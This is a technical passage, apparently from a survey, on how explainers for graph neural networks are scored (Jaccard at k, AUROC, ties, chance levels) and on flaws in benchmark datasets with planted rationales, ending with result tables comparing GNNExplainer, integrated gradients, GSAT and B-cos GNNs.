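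Suppose a graph has 25 nodes, and its five rationale nodes rank 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8. There are 5 × 20 = 100 pairs of a rationale node and an irrelevant node. The rationale nodes at ranks 7 and 8 each have three irrelevant nodes above them, so six pairs are in the wrong order and AUROC is 0.94. Only three of the top five nodes belong to the rationale, so Jaccard at 5 is 3/7, or 0.43.

The table compares this ranking with three others. It also gives average precision, which *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) accepts as an alternative to AUROC. To calculate it, we go down the ranking, work out the precision at each rationale node, and average the results.

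| Ranks of the rationale nodes | Jaccard | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 25 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

When four rationale nodes rank at the top and one at the very bottom, Jaccard is higher than in the first row but AUROC is lower. The bottom node reduces the number of hits by one, but it puts 20 pairs in the wrong order. In the last row, the top five contain no rationale nodes, yet AUROC is still 0.75. Average precision is most sensitive to mistakes at the very top, so one irrelevant node in first place lowers it to 0.71.

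Adding irrelevant nodes that are easy to rank can also raise AUROC. If 100 of them are added at the bottom of the first ranking, AUROC rises from 0.94 to 0.99, because there are now 600 pairs and still only six mistakes, while Jaccard stays at 0.43. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports this problem in a search for circuits, the connections inside a neural network that carry out a given task. The true circuits were sparse, with a median of 5.7% of the edges. According to the paper, a method with a high AUROC may still miss most of the true edges if it can select no more edges than the true circuit has.

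Groß and colleagues use Jaccard at k as their main measure and report AUROC mostly for comparison with earlier work. This is reasonable for users who will look only at the few highlighted atoms. AUROC is more useful for checking whether a method has missed part of the rationale completely, because Jaccard is the same whether the missing node is at rank 6 or rank 25.

### Chance levels

A random ranking has an average AUROC of 0.5, whatever the size of the graph or the rationale. If AUROC is well below 0.5, the scores still distinguish the rationale from the rest of the graph, but they tend to rank it lower. This can happen with signed scores if the rationale counts against the predicted class.

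The chance level of Jaccard at k depends on how much of the graph belongs to the rationale. In the version of BA-2Motifs that Groß and colleagues used, graphs have about 24 nodes, five of them in the motif. A random choice of five nodes includes 25/24, or 1.04, motif nodes on average. Using this average as the number of hits h in h/(2k − h) gives about 0.12, while the exact average over all possible choices is 0.13. For their molecules, with about 52 nodes and a rationale of eight, the formula gives 0.08 and the exact average is 0.09.

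The chance level rises quickly as rationales get larger. If the rationale contains a share q of the nodes, a random ranking has a Jaccard score of roughly q/(2 − q). In one B-XAIC task, the network must decide whether a molecule has more than four rings, and the rationale covers 64% of the atoms on average. A random ranking would score about 0.47 on this task.

Setting k to the size of the rationale makes scores comparable across explainers on the same dataset. Groß and colleagues argue that it also makes them comparable across datasets, but a Jaccard score of 0.47 would be far above chance on BA-2Motifs and no better than chance on the ring task.

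Random variation also matters if the test set is small. On a single graph with five rationale nodes out of 24, the AUROC of a random ranking has a standard deviation of 0.15, so a value of 0.65 is only weak evidence that the method ranks nodes better than chance. Averaging over 100 graphs reduces the standard deviation to 0.015.

### Ties

The path example shows how much ties can matter. When we integrated gradients over node features, node a scored 4 and the other three nodes scored 0. The rationale is a, b and c, so there are three pairs to compare: a with d, b with d, and c with d. The first is in the right order, and the other two are ties.

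The formula above, which Groß and colleagues use, counts only strictly higher scores, so AUROC is 1/3, or 0.33. The area under the curve gives ties half credit, so it is 2/3, or 0.67. For Jaccard at 3, the top three nodes are a and two of the three tied nodes. The score is 1 if those two are b and c, and 0.5 if one of them is d. Breaking the ties at random gives 0.67 on average.

Under the strict rule, a method that gives every node the same score has an AUROC of 0. This looks worse than random, although the method doesn't rank the nodes at all. Giving half credit for ties raises its AUROC to 0.5.

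Software often breaks ties by the order of the nodes. Programs that plant motifs may add the motif's nodes last, in which case the order determines whether tied motif nodes end up in the top k. Shuffling the nodes before ranking removes this bias.

Ties can also come from rounding. A sigmoid preserves the order of scores, so in exact arithmetic it leaves AUROC unchanged. But *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (2022) found that the AUROC of gradient scores on BA-Shapes changed with a threshold on the scores and with the sigmoid's temperature, which controls its steepness and ranged from 10^−18 to 10^5. At such extremes, a computer rounds many different scores to the same number, which probably explains much of the change. The paper settled on the average AUROC over the whole range of temperatures.

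### Which pairs to count

There are two ways to calculate a single AUROC for a dataset of many graphs. One is to calculate it for each graph and take the average. The other is to pool the nodes of all the graphs and calculate it once, which also compares rationale nodes in one graph with irrelevant nodes in another.

Suppose two graphs of the same size have rationales of the same size. In the first, the rationale nodes score 0.9 and the others 0.7. In the second, the rationale nodes score 0.6 and the others 0.3. Both rankings are perfect, so the average AUROC is 1. But in the pooled list, the second graph's rationale nodes rank below the first graph's irrelevant nodes, so a quarter of all pairs of a rationale node and an irrelevant node are in the wrong order, and AUROC is 0.75.

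Pooling is likely to suit GSAT better than integrated gradients. GSAT's penalty pulls the scores of irrelevant edges towards the same value in every graph. Integrated gradients scores add up to the change in the model's output, so they tend to be larger in graphs with more confident predictions. This difference in scale doesn't matter to a user who looks at one molecule at a time, so the average over graphs is a better guide for that user. The formula in Groß and colleagues' paper covers a single graph, which implies averaging over graphs.

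For node classification, researchers must also decide how much of the graph to include in the score. The usual rule, described in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021), treats edges inside motifs as positive and all others as negative. But edges outside the explained node's computation graph cannot affect the prediction, so ranking them last is not evidence of a good explanation. Suppose a method has an AUROC of 0.7 among the motif edges and 100 irrelevant edges near the node. Adding 900 distant edges with a score of 0 raises the AUROC to 0.97, provided all the motif edges score above 0. DIG's PGExplainer code has a function that extracts a node's neighbourhood, up to three steps away by default. Scoring only the edges in this neighbourhood would be a stricter test.

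An AUROC sometimes measures an explainer's stability rather than its agreement with a rationale. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) took each explainer's top k edges on the original graph as the correct answer, then measured how well the explainer's scores on a noisy copy of the graph recovered them. A method that is wrong in the same way on both graphs would do well on this test. The paper could not calculate an AUROC for SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer, two other post-hoc explainers, because they do not provide a weight for every edge. It also compared sets of top-ranked nodes.

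### Nodes or edges

Groß and colleagues score nodes because their B-cos networks split a prediction into contributions from nodes. Integrated gradients over node features also gives node scores without conversion. Scoring edges instead would require a rule for converting node scores to edge scores, rather than the reverse.

Node scores can also miss important differences in edges. In BA-2Motifs, the network must distinguish a five-node cycle from a five-node house, which is the same cycle plus an edge joining the two nodes below the roof. The rationale has five nodes in both cases, so a perfect node score does not show whether the explanation picked out that edge.

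In three of the seven B-XAIC tasks, the model predicts whether a molecule contains boron, phosphorus or a halogen, so the rationale consists of single atoms with no edges between them. Proszewska and colleagues therefore evaluate edges only on the other four tasks, which means their node and edge averages cover different sets of tasks.

If a graph contains several motifs, neither Jaccard nor AUROC tests whether an explanation separates them. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) tests this with adjusted mutual information, a measure from cluster analysis that compares two ways of dividing nodes into groups and corrects for agreement expected by chance.

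### Fixed cut-offs and thresholds

Some studies use the same number of top-ranked elements for every graph. Precision at 5, for example, is the share of the top five elements that belong to the rationale. If the rationale has five elements, precision at 5 equals h/5 and ranks explanations of a single graph in the same order as Jaccard at 5. If the rationale has eight atoms, precision at 5 can be perfect even though the explanation leaves out three of them. It cannot exceed 0.2 when the rationale is a single boron atom.

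*Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks by Extending Explainability Methods* (2021) measures recall instead. On BA-Shapes, this is the share of true edges that rank in the top five. A house has six edges, so if all six count as true, even a perfect explanation scores only 0.83. For benzene rings in molecules, the paper uses the top five or six edges.

Other studies select a fixed share of each graph. If a study takes the top quarter of a 52-node graph, it selects 13 nodes, so even a perfect ranking of an eight-node rationale has a Jaccard score of only 8/13, or 0.62. When a molecule has several acceptable rationales, some benchmarks compare the explanation with each one and keep the best score.

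A threshold on the scores lets the size of the explanation vary, but its effect depends on the scale of each method's scores. Even if GSAT ranks a graph's edges perfectly, a threshold of 0.5 can select all of them. If five of the 24 edges belong to the motif, the Jaccard score is then 0.21. Simpson and colleagues note that the literature does not specify a threshold, and they leave finding a suitable value to future work.

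### Knowing the size of the rationale

Setting k to the size of the rationale avoids these problems, but it gives every method information that a user would not have. A chemist who wants to know which atoms make a molecule toxic does not know in advance how many there are. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* uses the known rationale to set both the number of nodes and the number of separate pieces for all the methods it compares. Where no rationale is known, it selects 30% of the nodes.

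If the ranking is perfect but the guessed rationale size is wrong, the Jaccard score is the smaller of the guessed and true sizes divided by the larger. Selecting 30% of a 24-node graph means taking about seven nodes, which gives 5/7, or 0.71, for a five-node motif. Selecting 30% of a 52-atom molecule means taking about 16 atoms, which gives 0.5 for an eight-atom rationale. Jaccard at k is therefore an optimistic estimate of how closely the highlighted part would match the rationale in practice.

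The information should help GSAT more than GNNExplainer, whose penalties already push each edge to be clearly in or out of the explanation. Jaccard at k does not measure this difference, or how well a method adapts to rationales of different sizes. Miao and colleagues present this adaptability as a strength of GSAT on handwritten digits.

Groß and colleagues describe a way to choose the size without knowing the rationale, although they don't use it for their scores. It selects the smallest set of nodes whose contributions add up to a target share of the output. By completeness, integrated gradients scores add up to the change in the output, so we can apply the same rule to a share of that change. In the path example, the scores from edge weights were 1 for a, 2 for b, 1 for c and 0 for d. A target of 90% selects a, b and c, which is the rationale. With the scores from node features, the same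 target selects only a.

### Graphs without a rationale

AUROC is defined only when at least one node is inside the rationale and at least one is outside it. Otherwise there are no pairs to count and the formula divides by zero. Jaccard at k is also undefined for an empty rationale, and it is always 1 for a rationale that covers the whole graph.

Empty rationales are common in chemistry. If a network correctly predicts that a molecule contains no boron, no atom is more responsible for that answer than any other. In B-XAIC's boron task, about 98% of the molecules contain no boron. Leaving them out makes AUROC usable but leaves untested whether a method highlights atoms when it shouldn't.

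Proszewska and colleagues test these molecules separately. An explanation gets 1 if none of its scores is an outlier and 0 otherwise. They identify outliers from the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. By the usual convention, an outlier lies more than 1.5 times this range below the 25th percentile or above the 75th.

The test detects explanations that highlight one atom but can miss explanations that highlight many. If 30% of the atoms score 1 and the rest score 0, the interquartile range is 1 and no score is an outlier, so the explanation passes.

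They also average the outlier score with AUROC on the other molecules, which is questionable because the two results are more informative when reported separately. A method that rated every atom equally would get an outlier score of 1 and, with half credit for ties, an AUROC of 0.5. Its average of 0.75 would beat every explainer in their main comparison on nodes, where the best average was 0.67.

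## Datasets with known rationales and their defects

Jaccard at k and AUROC both score an explanation by how well it matches the marked rationale. But dataset makers mark the rationale before anyone trains a network, and the network may learn to predict the label from something else.

### How five common datasets are built

| Dataset | Graphs | Label | Marked rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | random graph with a motif | house or cycle | the five motif nodes |
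| Spurious-Motif | base graph with a motif | cycle, house or crane | the motif |
| MUTAG | molecules | causes mutations or not | NO2 and NH2 groups |
| MNIST-75sp | images of digits | 0 to 9 | patches that are not black |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | molecules with an added ring | one of nine ring types | six carbons and two halogens |

The "BA" in BA-2Motifs stands for Barabási–Albert, a type of random graph that grows one node at a time, with new nodes more likely to attach to nodes that already have many neighbours. Groß and colleagues generated their own version with 1,000 graphs so that they knew exactly which nodes belonged to the motif. Each node's only feature is its degree, encoded as a one-hot vector.

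In Spurious-Motif, the base graph is a tree, a ladder or a wheel, and the motif alone determines the label. In the training set, each motif appears with its assigned base graph with probability b, and with each of the other two with probability (1 − b)/2. At b = 1/3, the base graph is unrelated to the label. At b = 0.9, a network that recognises only the base graph gets 90% of the training graphs right but a third of the test graphs, where the pairing is random.

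The name MUTAG refers to two datasets. One is a 1991 collection of nitro compounds. The other, also called Mutagenicity, contains the 4,337 molecules that Ying and colleagues used. *DT+GNN* (2022), which introduces a GNN made of decision trees, warns that confusing the two leads to wrong rationales. Every molecule in the 1991 set contains an NO2 group, so NO2 cannot explain why only some of them cause mutations.

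MNIST-75sp divides each image of a handwritten digit into at most 75 patches of similar brightness, called superpixels. Groß and colleagues describe each patch by its brightness, one minus its brightness, and the two coordinates of its centre. They remove edges between patches whose centres are more than a tenth of the image's width apart.

Groß and colleagues built the 9,000 molecules in Di-Halo-Benzene by attaching a benzene ring with two halogen atoms to random molecular scaffolds from ZINC, a chemical database. The halogens are both chlorine, both fluorine or both bromine. They sit on neighbouring carbons (ortho), on carbons with one other between them (meta), or on opposite sides of the ring (para). Each of the nine combinations of halogen and position is a class, so a network needs the atom types to identify the halogen and the structure to identify the position.

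### How a marked rationale can be wrong

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, identified several ways in which a comparison with the rationale can mislead. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises them as follows:

- Bias terms: a network can predict one class by default and look only for evidence of the other. The motif of the default class then plays no part in the prediction.
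- Redundant evidence: if part of a motif is enough to identify it, the network may ignore the rest.
- Trivial explanations: a simple rule, such as choosing the nearest neighbours of the explained node, may find the rationale without examining the network at all.
- Weak or misaligned networks: an inaccurate network may never have learned the rationale, and some architectures force a network to process other parts of the graph as well.

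Faber and colleagues still preferred planted rationales to the main alternative, deleting the explanation and checking whether the prediction changes. If a graph contains two motifs and either is enough for the label, deleting one does not change the prediction, even though the network used it. Deletion also produces graphs unlike the training data.

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) raise similar concerns in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, emphasising that a graph may contain several sufficient rationales and that a network may learn only one of them. Their software library, GraphXAI, contains datasets and measures designed with these problems in mind.

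### House or cycle

BA-2Motifs is vulnerable to most of these problems. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge, which creates a triangle. A network can detect the triangle and predict "cycle" whenever there is none. For a house, a correct explanation would highlight the triangle's three nodes. If the other two of the explanation's five top-ranked nodes lie outside the motif, its Jaccard score is 0.43. For a cycle, the network is responding to the absence of a triangle, so there is no particular set of nodes to highlight.

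DT+GNN behaved much the same way. It learned to recognize houses and treated cycles as "not houses". Its explanations matched the rationale for houses but not for cycles.

A network can also solve the task without looking for either motif. The graphs that Groß and colleagues generated have an average of 23.7 nodes and 48.4 edges, or 24.2 edges if we count each edge once instead of once per direction. These are exactly the averages we would expect if the base graph is a tree, joined to the motif by one edge. A tree has one edge fewer than it has nodes, and the joining edge makes up the difference. The cycle has five edges and the house has six, so

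Σ (degree(v)/2 − 1) = edges − nodes = 0 for a cycle and 1 for a house

where the sum runs over all nodes. Because each node's degree is already its feature, a network can compute this sum without passing a single message. A node with one neighbour contributes −0.5, a node with two contributes 0, and a node with six contributes 2. A faithful explanation would rank the best-connected nodes of the base graph first and score badly against the motif. This doesn't prove that trained GINs use the shortcut, but their perfect accuracy on this dataset doesn't rule it out.

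If the base graph is a tree, a trivial rule also finds the rationale. Deleting nodes with only one neighbour until no such nodes remain removes the whole base graph and leaves the motif. This rule would get a perfect Jaccard score and AUROC without using the network.

There is evidence that networks do learn different solutions to such tasks. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Scarcity of Benchmarks for Graph XAI*, cite their earlier finding that different architectures, all trained to perfect accuracy, relied on rationales that differed from the marked ones but were equally valid.

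Trivial rules can find the motif even more easily in the node-classification datasets from the GNNExplainer paper, because the motif usually surrounds the node to be explained. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, simple baselines such as PageRank, which ranks nodes by how well connected they are, almost always beat purpose-built explainers on these datasets in the *GraphFramEx* (2022) experiments.

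### When the network learns the base graph

The main problem with Spurious-Motif is that networks trained on it perform poorly. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, a plain GIN did little better than guessing. A post-hoc explainer that correctly showed such a network relying on the base graph would score low, because the known rationale is the motif. The dataset suits GSAT better, because Miao and colleagues wanted to know whether training could make a network use the motif.

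*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) uses a similar dataset, MixMotif, to test explainers on a deliberately biased network. A good explanation should show that this network relies on the base graph, but PGExplainer highlighted the motif, much as it did for a network trained on unbiased data. PGExplainer would have scored high against the marked motif for both networks, even though its explanation of the biased one was misleading.

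### Atoms and patches

In real molecules, the boundary of the rationale is often unclear. For MUTAG, Agarwal and colleagues count a carbon ring with an NO2 or NH2 group as a valid rationale, while other researchers mark only the group. An explanation that selects an NO2 group and its six-carbon ring, nine atoms in total, has a Jaccard score of 1 if the ring belongs to the rationale and 0.33 if it doesn't.

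Another difficulty is that the labels come from tests on bacteria, and a molecule can cause mutations without containing either group. GraphXAI therefore keeps only the 1,768 of the 4,337 molecules whose label matches the presence or absence of five chosen groups. The rationale and the label now agree, but the task is easier because a network only has to detect the five groups, not predict mutations in general.

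When a molecule has several valid rationales, Agarwal and colleagues compare the explanation with each and keep the best Jaccard score. This works well if a molecule has two benzene rings and the network relies on one. But if the network uses both and the explanation correctly selects all 12 atoms, the score is only 0.5, because GraphXAI treats each ring as a separate rationale. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues avoided this by also accepting the two rings together as a valid rationale.

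In MNIST-75sp, every patch in the rationale has a brightness above 0 and every other patch has a brightness of exactly 0, so ranking the patches by brightness alone gives a perfect score. This also favours integrated gradients with a zero reference input, although the extra feature, one minus the brightness, reduces the advantage.

The patches a network uses may also differ from the marked ones. A 3 differs from an 8 in the gaps on its left side, which are black, so a network that checks for them would be using patches outside the rationale. It could also ignore many of the bright patches, since a 3 and an 8 share most of their right side.

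Di-Halo-Benzene has a better rationale, but it is still larger than necessary. A network can identify the class from the type of halogen and the distance between the two halogen atoms, so the shortest path between them is enough. The table shows how an explanation would score if it included this path and its remaining choices were all outside the rationale (X stands for a halogen).

| Position | Shortest route | Atoms on the route | Jaccard at 8 |
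|---|---|---|---|
| Ortho | X–C–C–X | 4 | 0.33 |
| Meta | X–C–C–C–X | 5 | 0.45 |
| Para | X–C–C–C–C–X | 6 | 0.60 |

Such an explanation would describe the network equally well in all three cases, but it would score almost twice as high on para molecules as on ortho ones. Groß and colleagues also don't state whether the scaffolds can contain halogens or benzene rings of their own. If the scaffolds can't contain either, looking for halogens is enough to find two of the eight atoms.

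### Graphs built to avoid the pitfalls

Faber et al. designed three benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation. He et al. tested GNNExplainer on versions of two of them, one with infected nodes and one with red and blue neighbours. In the infection task, the rationale is the path from the nearest infected node. If there are several shortest paths, the network could use any of them, so He et al. explained only nodes with a unique shortest path.

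Faber and colleagues tested several methods, including integrated gradients and GNNExplainer, and none did well on all three benchmarks. GNNExplainer can fail on the benchmark with red and blue neighbours, even though the known rationale is right, because it doesn't distinguish opposing evidence from irrelevant edges.

Agarwal and colleagues went further and built ShapeGGen, a generator that can produce many kinds of graphs. It works in four steps:

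1. Create many small subgraphs, each of which starts as a motif, such as a house, and grows by adding nodes that prefer well-connected neighbours.
2. Join the subgraphs so that every node has between 1 and K motifs within one step.
3. Label each node by the number of motifs within one step.
4. Give each node some features that correlate with its label and others that are random.

ShapeGGen marks the motif nodes near the explained node, the edges between them and the informative features. Users can change the size of the motif, the proportion of informative features and whether neighbouring nodes tend to be alike.

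On these generated graphs, Agarwal and colleagues compared eight explainers, including GNNExplainer and integrated gradients. SubgraphX, which searches for important subgraphs, was the most accurate on average, followed by GradCAM, and both were ahead of GNNExplainer and integrated gradients. No method did well on every measure, and explanations were less faithful when the motif was a house than when it was a triangle. The ranking did not carry over to three real molecular datasets, where gradient-based methods did best, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*

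Default predictions are still a problem with ShapeGGen. With K = 2, which Agarwal and colleagues used for their house graphs, every node has either one or two motifs within reach. A network can predict "one" unless it finds a second, so it doesn't need to recognise the marked house when a node has only one motif. The generator also doesn't ensure that a network uses all five nodes of a house, since finding the triangle may again be enough.

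### Testing whether a task needs the graph

Some graph datasets can be solved without using the edges. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (Coupette, Wayland and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this, called RINGS. Its two criteria are that the structure and the features both contain information relevant to the task (P1) and that they complement each other (P2).

To check P1, they train networks on altered copies of a dataset. In some copies they delete all the edges, connect every pair of nodes, or replace the edges with random ones. In others they keep the edges but replace the node features with random ones or with a unique identifier for each node. If networks do just as well on an altered copy, the altered part was not needed.

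One study tuned 273 models on 13 datasets and ran the best model for each version of a dataset, original or altered, 100 times. Networks performed significantly better on the original version than on every altered one for only three datasets (COLLAB, MolHIV and NCI1). On a dataset of enzymes, networks did better without edges.

The results for the 1991 version of MUTAG cast doubt on both parts of a typical rationale, the bonds and the atom types. Replacing the bonds with random ones made no significant difference to accuracy, though it lowered AUROC. Replacing the atom types with identifiers made no significant difference to either. If networks can predict as well without knowing which atoms are nitrogen or oxygen, good accuracy is no evidence that they recognise NO2. Coupette and colleagues recommend keeping the data but finding a more suitable task for it.

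For P2, they compare how far apart two nodes are in the graph with how different their features are. If D_S and D_F are these two distances, each scaled so that the largest value in the graph is 1, the score for a graph with n nodes is

γ = Σ |D_S(u, v) − D_F(u, v)| / (n² − n), summed over all ordered pairs of different nodes

A γ near 0 means that features and structure contain much the same information. But γ can be high even when the features add nothing to the structure. For example, two nodes at opposite ends of a graph can have the same degree, which increases γ even though degrees are calculated entirely from the edges.

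Groß and colleagues selected their datasets by these criteria but defined P1 differently. In their version, the label must depend on the structure, and a network that sees only the features must not be able to solve the task. They list BA-2Motifs, MNIST-75sp and Di-Halo-Benzene as meeting both criteria. Coupette and colleagues' main experiments included none of the three.

The claim is convincing for Di-Halo-Benzene but doubtful for the other two. In BA-2Motifs, node degrees alone can determine the label. In MNIST-75sp, the brightness and position of each patch already describe the image, so a network could in principle recognise the digit without any edges.

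Even a dataset that passes both tests may have a wrong rationale. RINGS alters all the edges or all the features at once, so it can show that a task needs the graph structure, but not which part of the structure it needs. NCI1 and MolHIV, two of the three datasets that Coupette and colleagues recommend keeping as they are, have no verified rationale.

### Finding rationales by Weisfeiler–Leman colouring

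Planted motifs are artificial, and marking rationales in real molecules takes expert knowledge. Fontanesi and colleagues avoid both problems by searching existing datasets for patterns that could serve as rationales. They use Weisfeiler–Leman colouring, the relabelling procedure used in the test that limits which graphs GIN can distinguish.

Each atom starts with a colour for its type. In every round, it gets a new colour that depends on the colours of its neighbours:

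new colour of v = HASH(colours of the neighbours of v)

HASH gives the same result only for the same collection of colours. After ℓ rounds, an atom's colour summarises its surroundings up to ℓ steps away. The method then builds a dataset as follows:

1. Count how many molecules of each class contain each colour.
2. Choose a colour that is much more common in one class than in the other.
3. Discard every molecule in which the presence or absence of this colour does not match the label.
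4. Mark all atoms within ℓ steps of an atom with this colour as the rationale.

It can also choose one colour for each class. Fontanesi and colleagues published 15 datasets made this way, each with between 901 and 5,872 molecules. They also provide a way to generate more than 2,000 others. Five of the 15 have a rationale for both classes, so there are 20 rationales in total.

Fontanesi and colleagues trained a GIN on each dataset and compared four explainers by AUROC on nodes. CAM did best, as it had in the 2020 test by Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues. Integrated gradients scored higher than GNNExplainer on 14 of the 20 rationales, averaging about 0.66 to GNNExplainer's 0.55. Across the 15 datasets, however, neither method ranked significantly better than random scores. Fontanesi and colleagues also calculated that ranking the methods at the 1% significance level required at least seven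 of their datasets. Many comparisons use fewer, and the one by Groß and colleagues uses three.

The colouring requires discrete features, such as atom types, and can't tell some patterns apart. For example, it gives the atoms in a ring of five carbons the same colour as those in a ring of six if the rings have no other atoms attached, because each atom has two identical neighbours. An ordinary GIN can't tell these atoms apart either, which makes this limit less serious. Fontanesi and colleagues also allow only two classes and at most one pattern per class.

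A more serious problem is that the method checks that the chosen pattern separates the classes, but not whether other patterns also do. In the "charlie" dataset, the rationale for class 0 is a single type of atom, while the rationale for class 1 is a pattern that extends three steps from its centre. The GIN that Fontanesi and colleagues selected for it has only one layer, yet it classified every molecule correctly. One layer cannot recognise a pattern that extends three steps, so the network probably predicts class 1 whenever the class 0 atom is absent.

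The explainers' scores fit this interpretation. Integrated gradients had an AUROC of 1.000 for class 0 but only 0.406 for class 1. GNNExplainer scored 0.385 for class 1, and even CAM reached only 0.599. These low class 1 scores are weak evidence against the explainers, because the network probably never used the rationale they were supposed to find.

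## Direct comparisons of the three methods

Miao and colleagues compared GSAT with GNNExplainer in 2022 and found GSAT well ahead on every dataset. Groß and colleagues compared all three methods in 2026. They found that GSAT did not beat GNNExplainer on graphs with a planted house or cycle, and that integrated gradients, which Miao and colleagues did not test, was far ahead of both on molecules. Both studies used a GIN backbone, so the disagreement must come from the data, the training or the scoring.

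### GSAT against GNNExplainer in 2022

Miao and colleagues trained a two-layer GIN and measured AUROC against the marked rationale, averaged over ten random seeds. They also tested PGExplainer, GraphMask, IB-subgraph and DIR. The table gives the best of these four for each dataset, with standard deviations.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | Best other method | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.674 ± 0.033 | GraphMask, 0.925 ± 0.081 | 0.987 ± 0.006 |
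| MUTAG | 0.620 ± 0.055 | IB-subgraph, 0.910 ± 0.066 | 0.996 ± 0.005 |
| MNIST-75sp | 0.590 ± 0.020 | GraphMask, 0.731 ± 0.064 | 0.834 ± 0.010 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | 0.626 ± 0.014 | DIR, 0.782 ± 0.013 | 0.785 ± 0.031 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.7 | 0.623 ± 0.036 | DIR, 0.777 ± 0.012 | 0.741 ± 0.053 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | 0.589 ± 0.019 | PGExplainer, 0.723 ± 0.029 | 0.720 ± 0.044 |

GSAT beats GNNExplainer by between 12 and 38 points. Its lead over the other methods is less consistent. On Spurious-Motif it is level with the best of them at b = 0.5 and b = 0.9, and slightly behind DIR at b = 0.7. The fine-tuned version, GSAT*, is ahead at all three values of b.

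Miao and colleagues tried four learning rates for GNNExplainer, from 0.001 to 1, and three strengths of the size penalty, and chose between them by AUROC on validation graphs. Careless tuning therefore does not explain its low scores. This selection gave GNNExplainer an advantage, because computing the AUROC requires knowing the rationale, which ordinary users do not know. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that in practice there is no clear measure for tuning a post-hoc method.

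In each of the ten runs, GNNExplainer explained a separately trained GIN, selected only by how well it predicted on the validation set, not by how easy it was to explain. The 2020 paper that introduced PGExplainer instead used one selected network and reported an AUROC for GNNExplainer of 0.742 on BA-2Motifs and 0.727 on MUTAG, 7 and 11 points higher than in the table. PGExplainer's own results were 8 and 26 points higher. The two studies may differ in other ways, but the gaps suggest that the choice of network can matter as much as the choice of explainer. GSAT still scored higher than the 2020 figures.

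The comparison also favours GSAT slightly in its choice of epoch. Miao and colleagues took GSAT's explanations from the epoch with the best validation performance, but took those of the post-hoc methods from the last epoch, although some of these methods get worse with longer training. GSAT's scores on MUTAG also look more general than they are. Miao and colleagues divided the whole dataset into training and validation molecules, then tested explanations on the mutagenic molecules that contain NO2 or NH2, so the test molecules appear to have already been used in training or validation.

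A second comparison on Spurious-Motif used another backbone and measured precision as the share of the top five elements that belonged to the motif. GSAT's precision was 0.519, 0.503 and 0.416 as b rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The DIR paper had reported 0.203, 0.167 and 0.066 for GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer's precision would fall steeply if the network it explained relied more and more on the base graph instead of the motif, so its explanations may have described that network correctly. This is a less plausible reason for the results on BA-2Motifs, because all the networks there classified almost every graph correctly.

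### All three methods in 2026

Groß and colleagues trained each model with five seeds and scored nodes instead of edges. They applied GNNExplainer and integrated gradients to an ordinary GIN, or to a GINE for the molecules. They trained new models for GSAT, starting from the published code. The test sets contained 100 BA-2Motif graphs, 900 molecules and 1,000 digits.

Their own proposal, B-cos GNNs, builds the explanation into the network's computation. It uses a layer that *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) introduced. An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by a weight vector w. A B-cos layer scales w to length 1 before doing so, and also multiplies by |cos(x, w)|^(B−1). The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With B = 2 and an input of length 1, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 0.81, but a cosine of 0.3 gives only 0.09. The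 network can therefore produce large outputs only by learning weights that resemble the inputs it responds to. For any particular graph, each layer amounts to multiplication by a matrix, and adding up messages is also linear, so the whole network reduces to a single matrix times the node features. Multiplying each entry of this matrix by its feature gives contributions that add up exactly to the output, and computing them takes one forward and one backward pass. With B = 2, B-cos GNNs had the best Jaccard score on every dataset, ranging from 0.84 to 0.96. Their predictions were worse than those of ordinary GNNs on two sets of real molecules, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.72 against 0.80 on NCI1 and 0.73 against 0.79 on MolHIV.

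The full results are:

| Dataset | Method | Jaccard at k | AUROC | Milliseconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif | GNNExplainer | 0.57 ± 0.14 | 0.82 ± 0.09 | 290.92 ± 6.42 |
| BA-2Motif | Integrated gradients | 0.54 ± 0.12 | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 61.35 ± 0.91 |
| BA-2Motif | GSAT | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.44 ± 0.02 |
| BA-2Motif | B-cos | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.62 ± 0.04 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | GNNExplainer | 0.36 ± 0.11 | 0.69 ± 0.12 | 316.06 ± 67.2 |
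| Di-Halo-Benzene | Integrated gradients | 0.83 ± 0.07 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 70.51 ± 0.67 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | GSAT | 0.48 ± 0.00 | 0.86 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.04 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | B-cos | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 1.17 ± 0.11 |
| MNIST-75sp | GNNExplainer | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.64 ± 0.05 | 327.03 ± 6.53 |
| MNIST-75sp | Integrated gradients | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 77.93 ± 5.00 |
| MNIST-75sp | GSAT | 0.61 ± 0.06 | 0.86 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.05 |
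| MNIST-75sp | B-cos | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.94 ± 0.07 |

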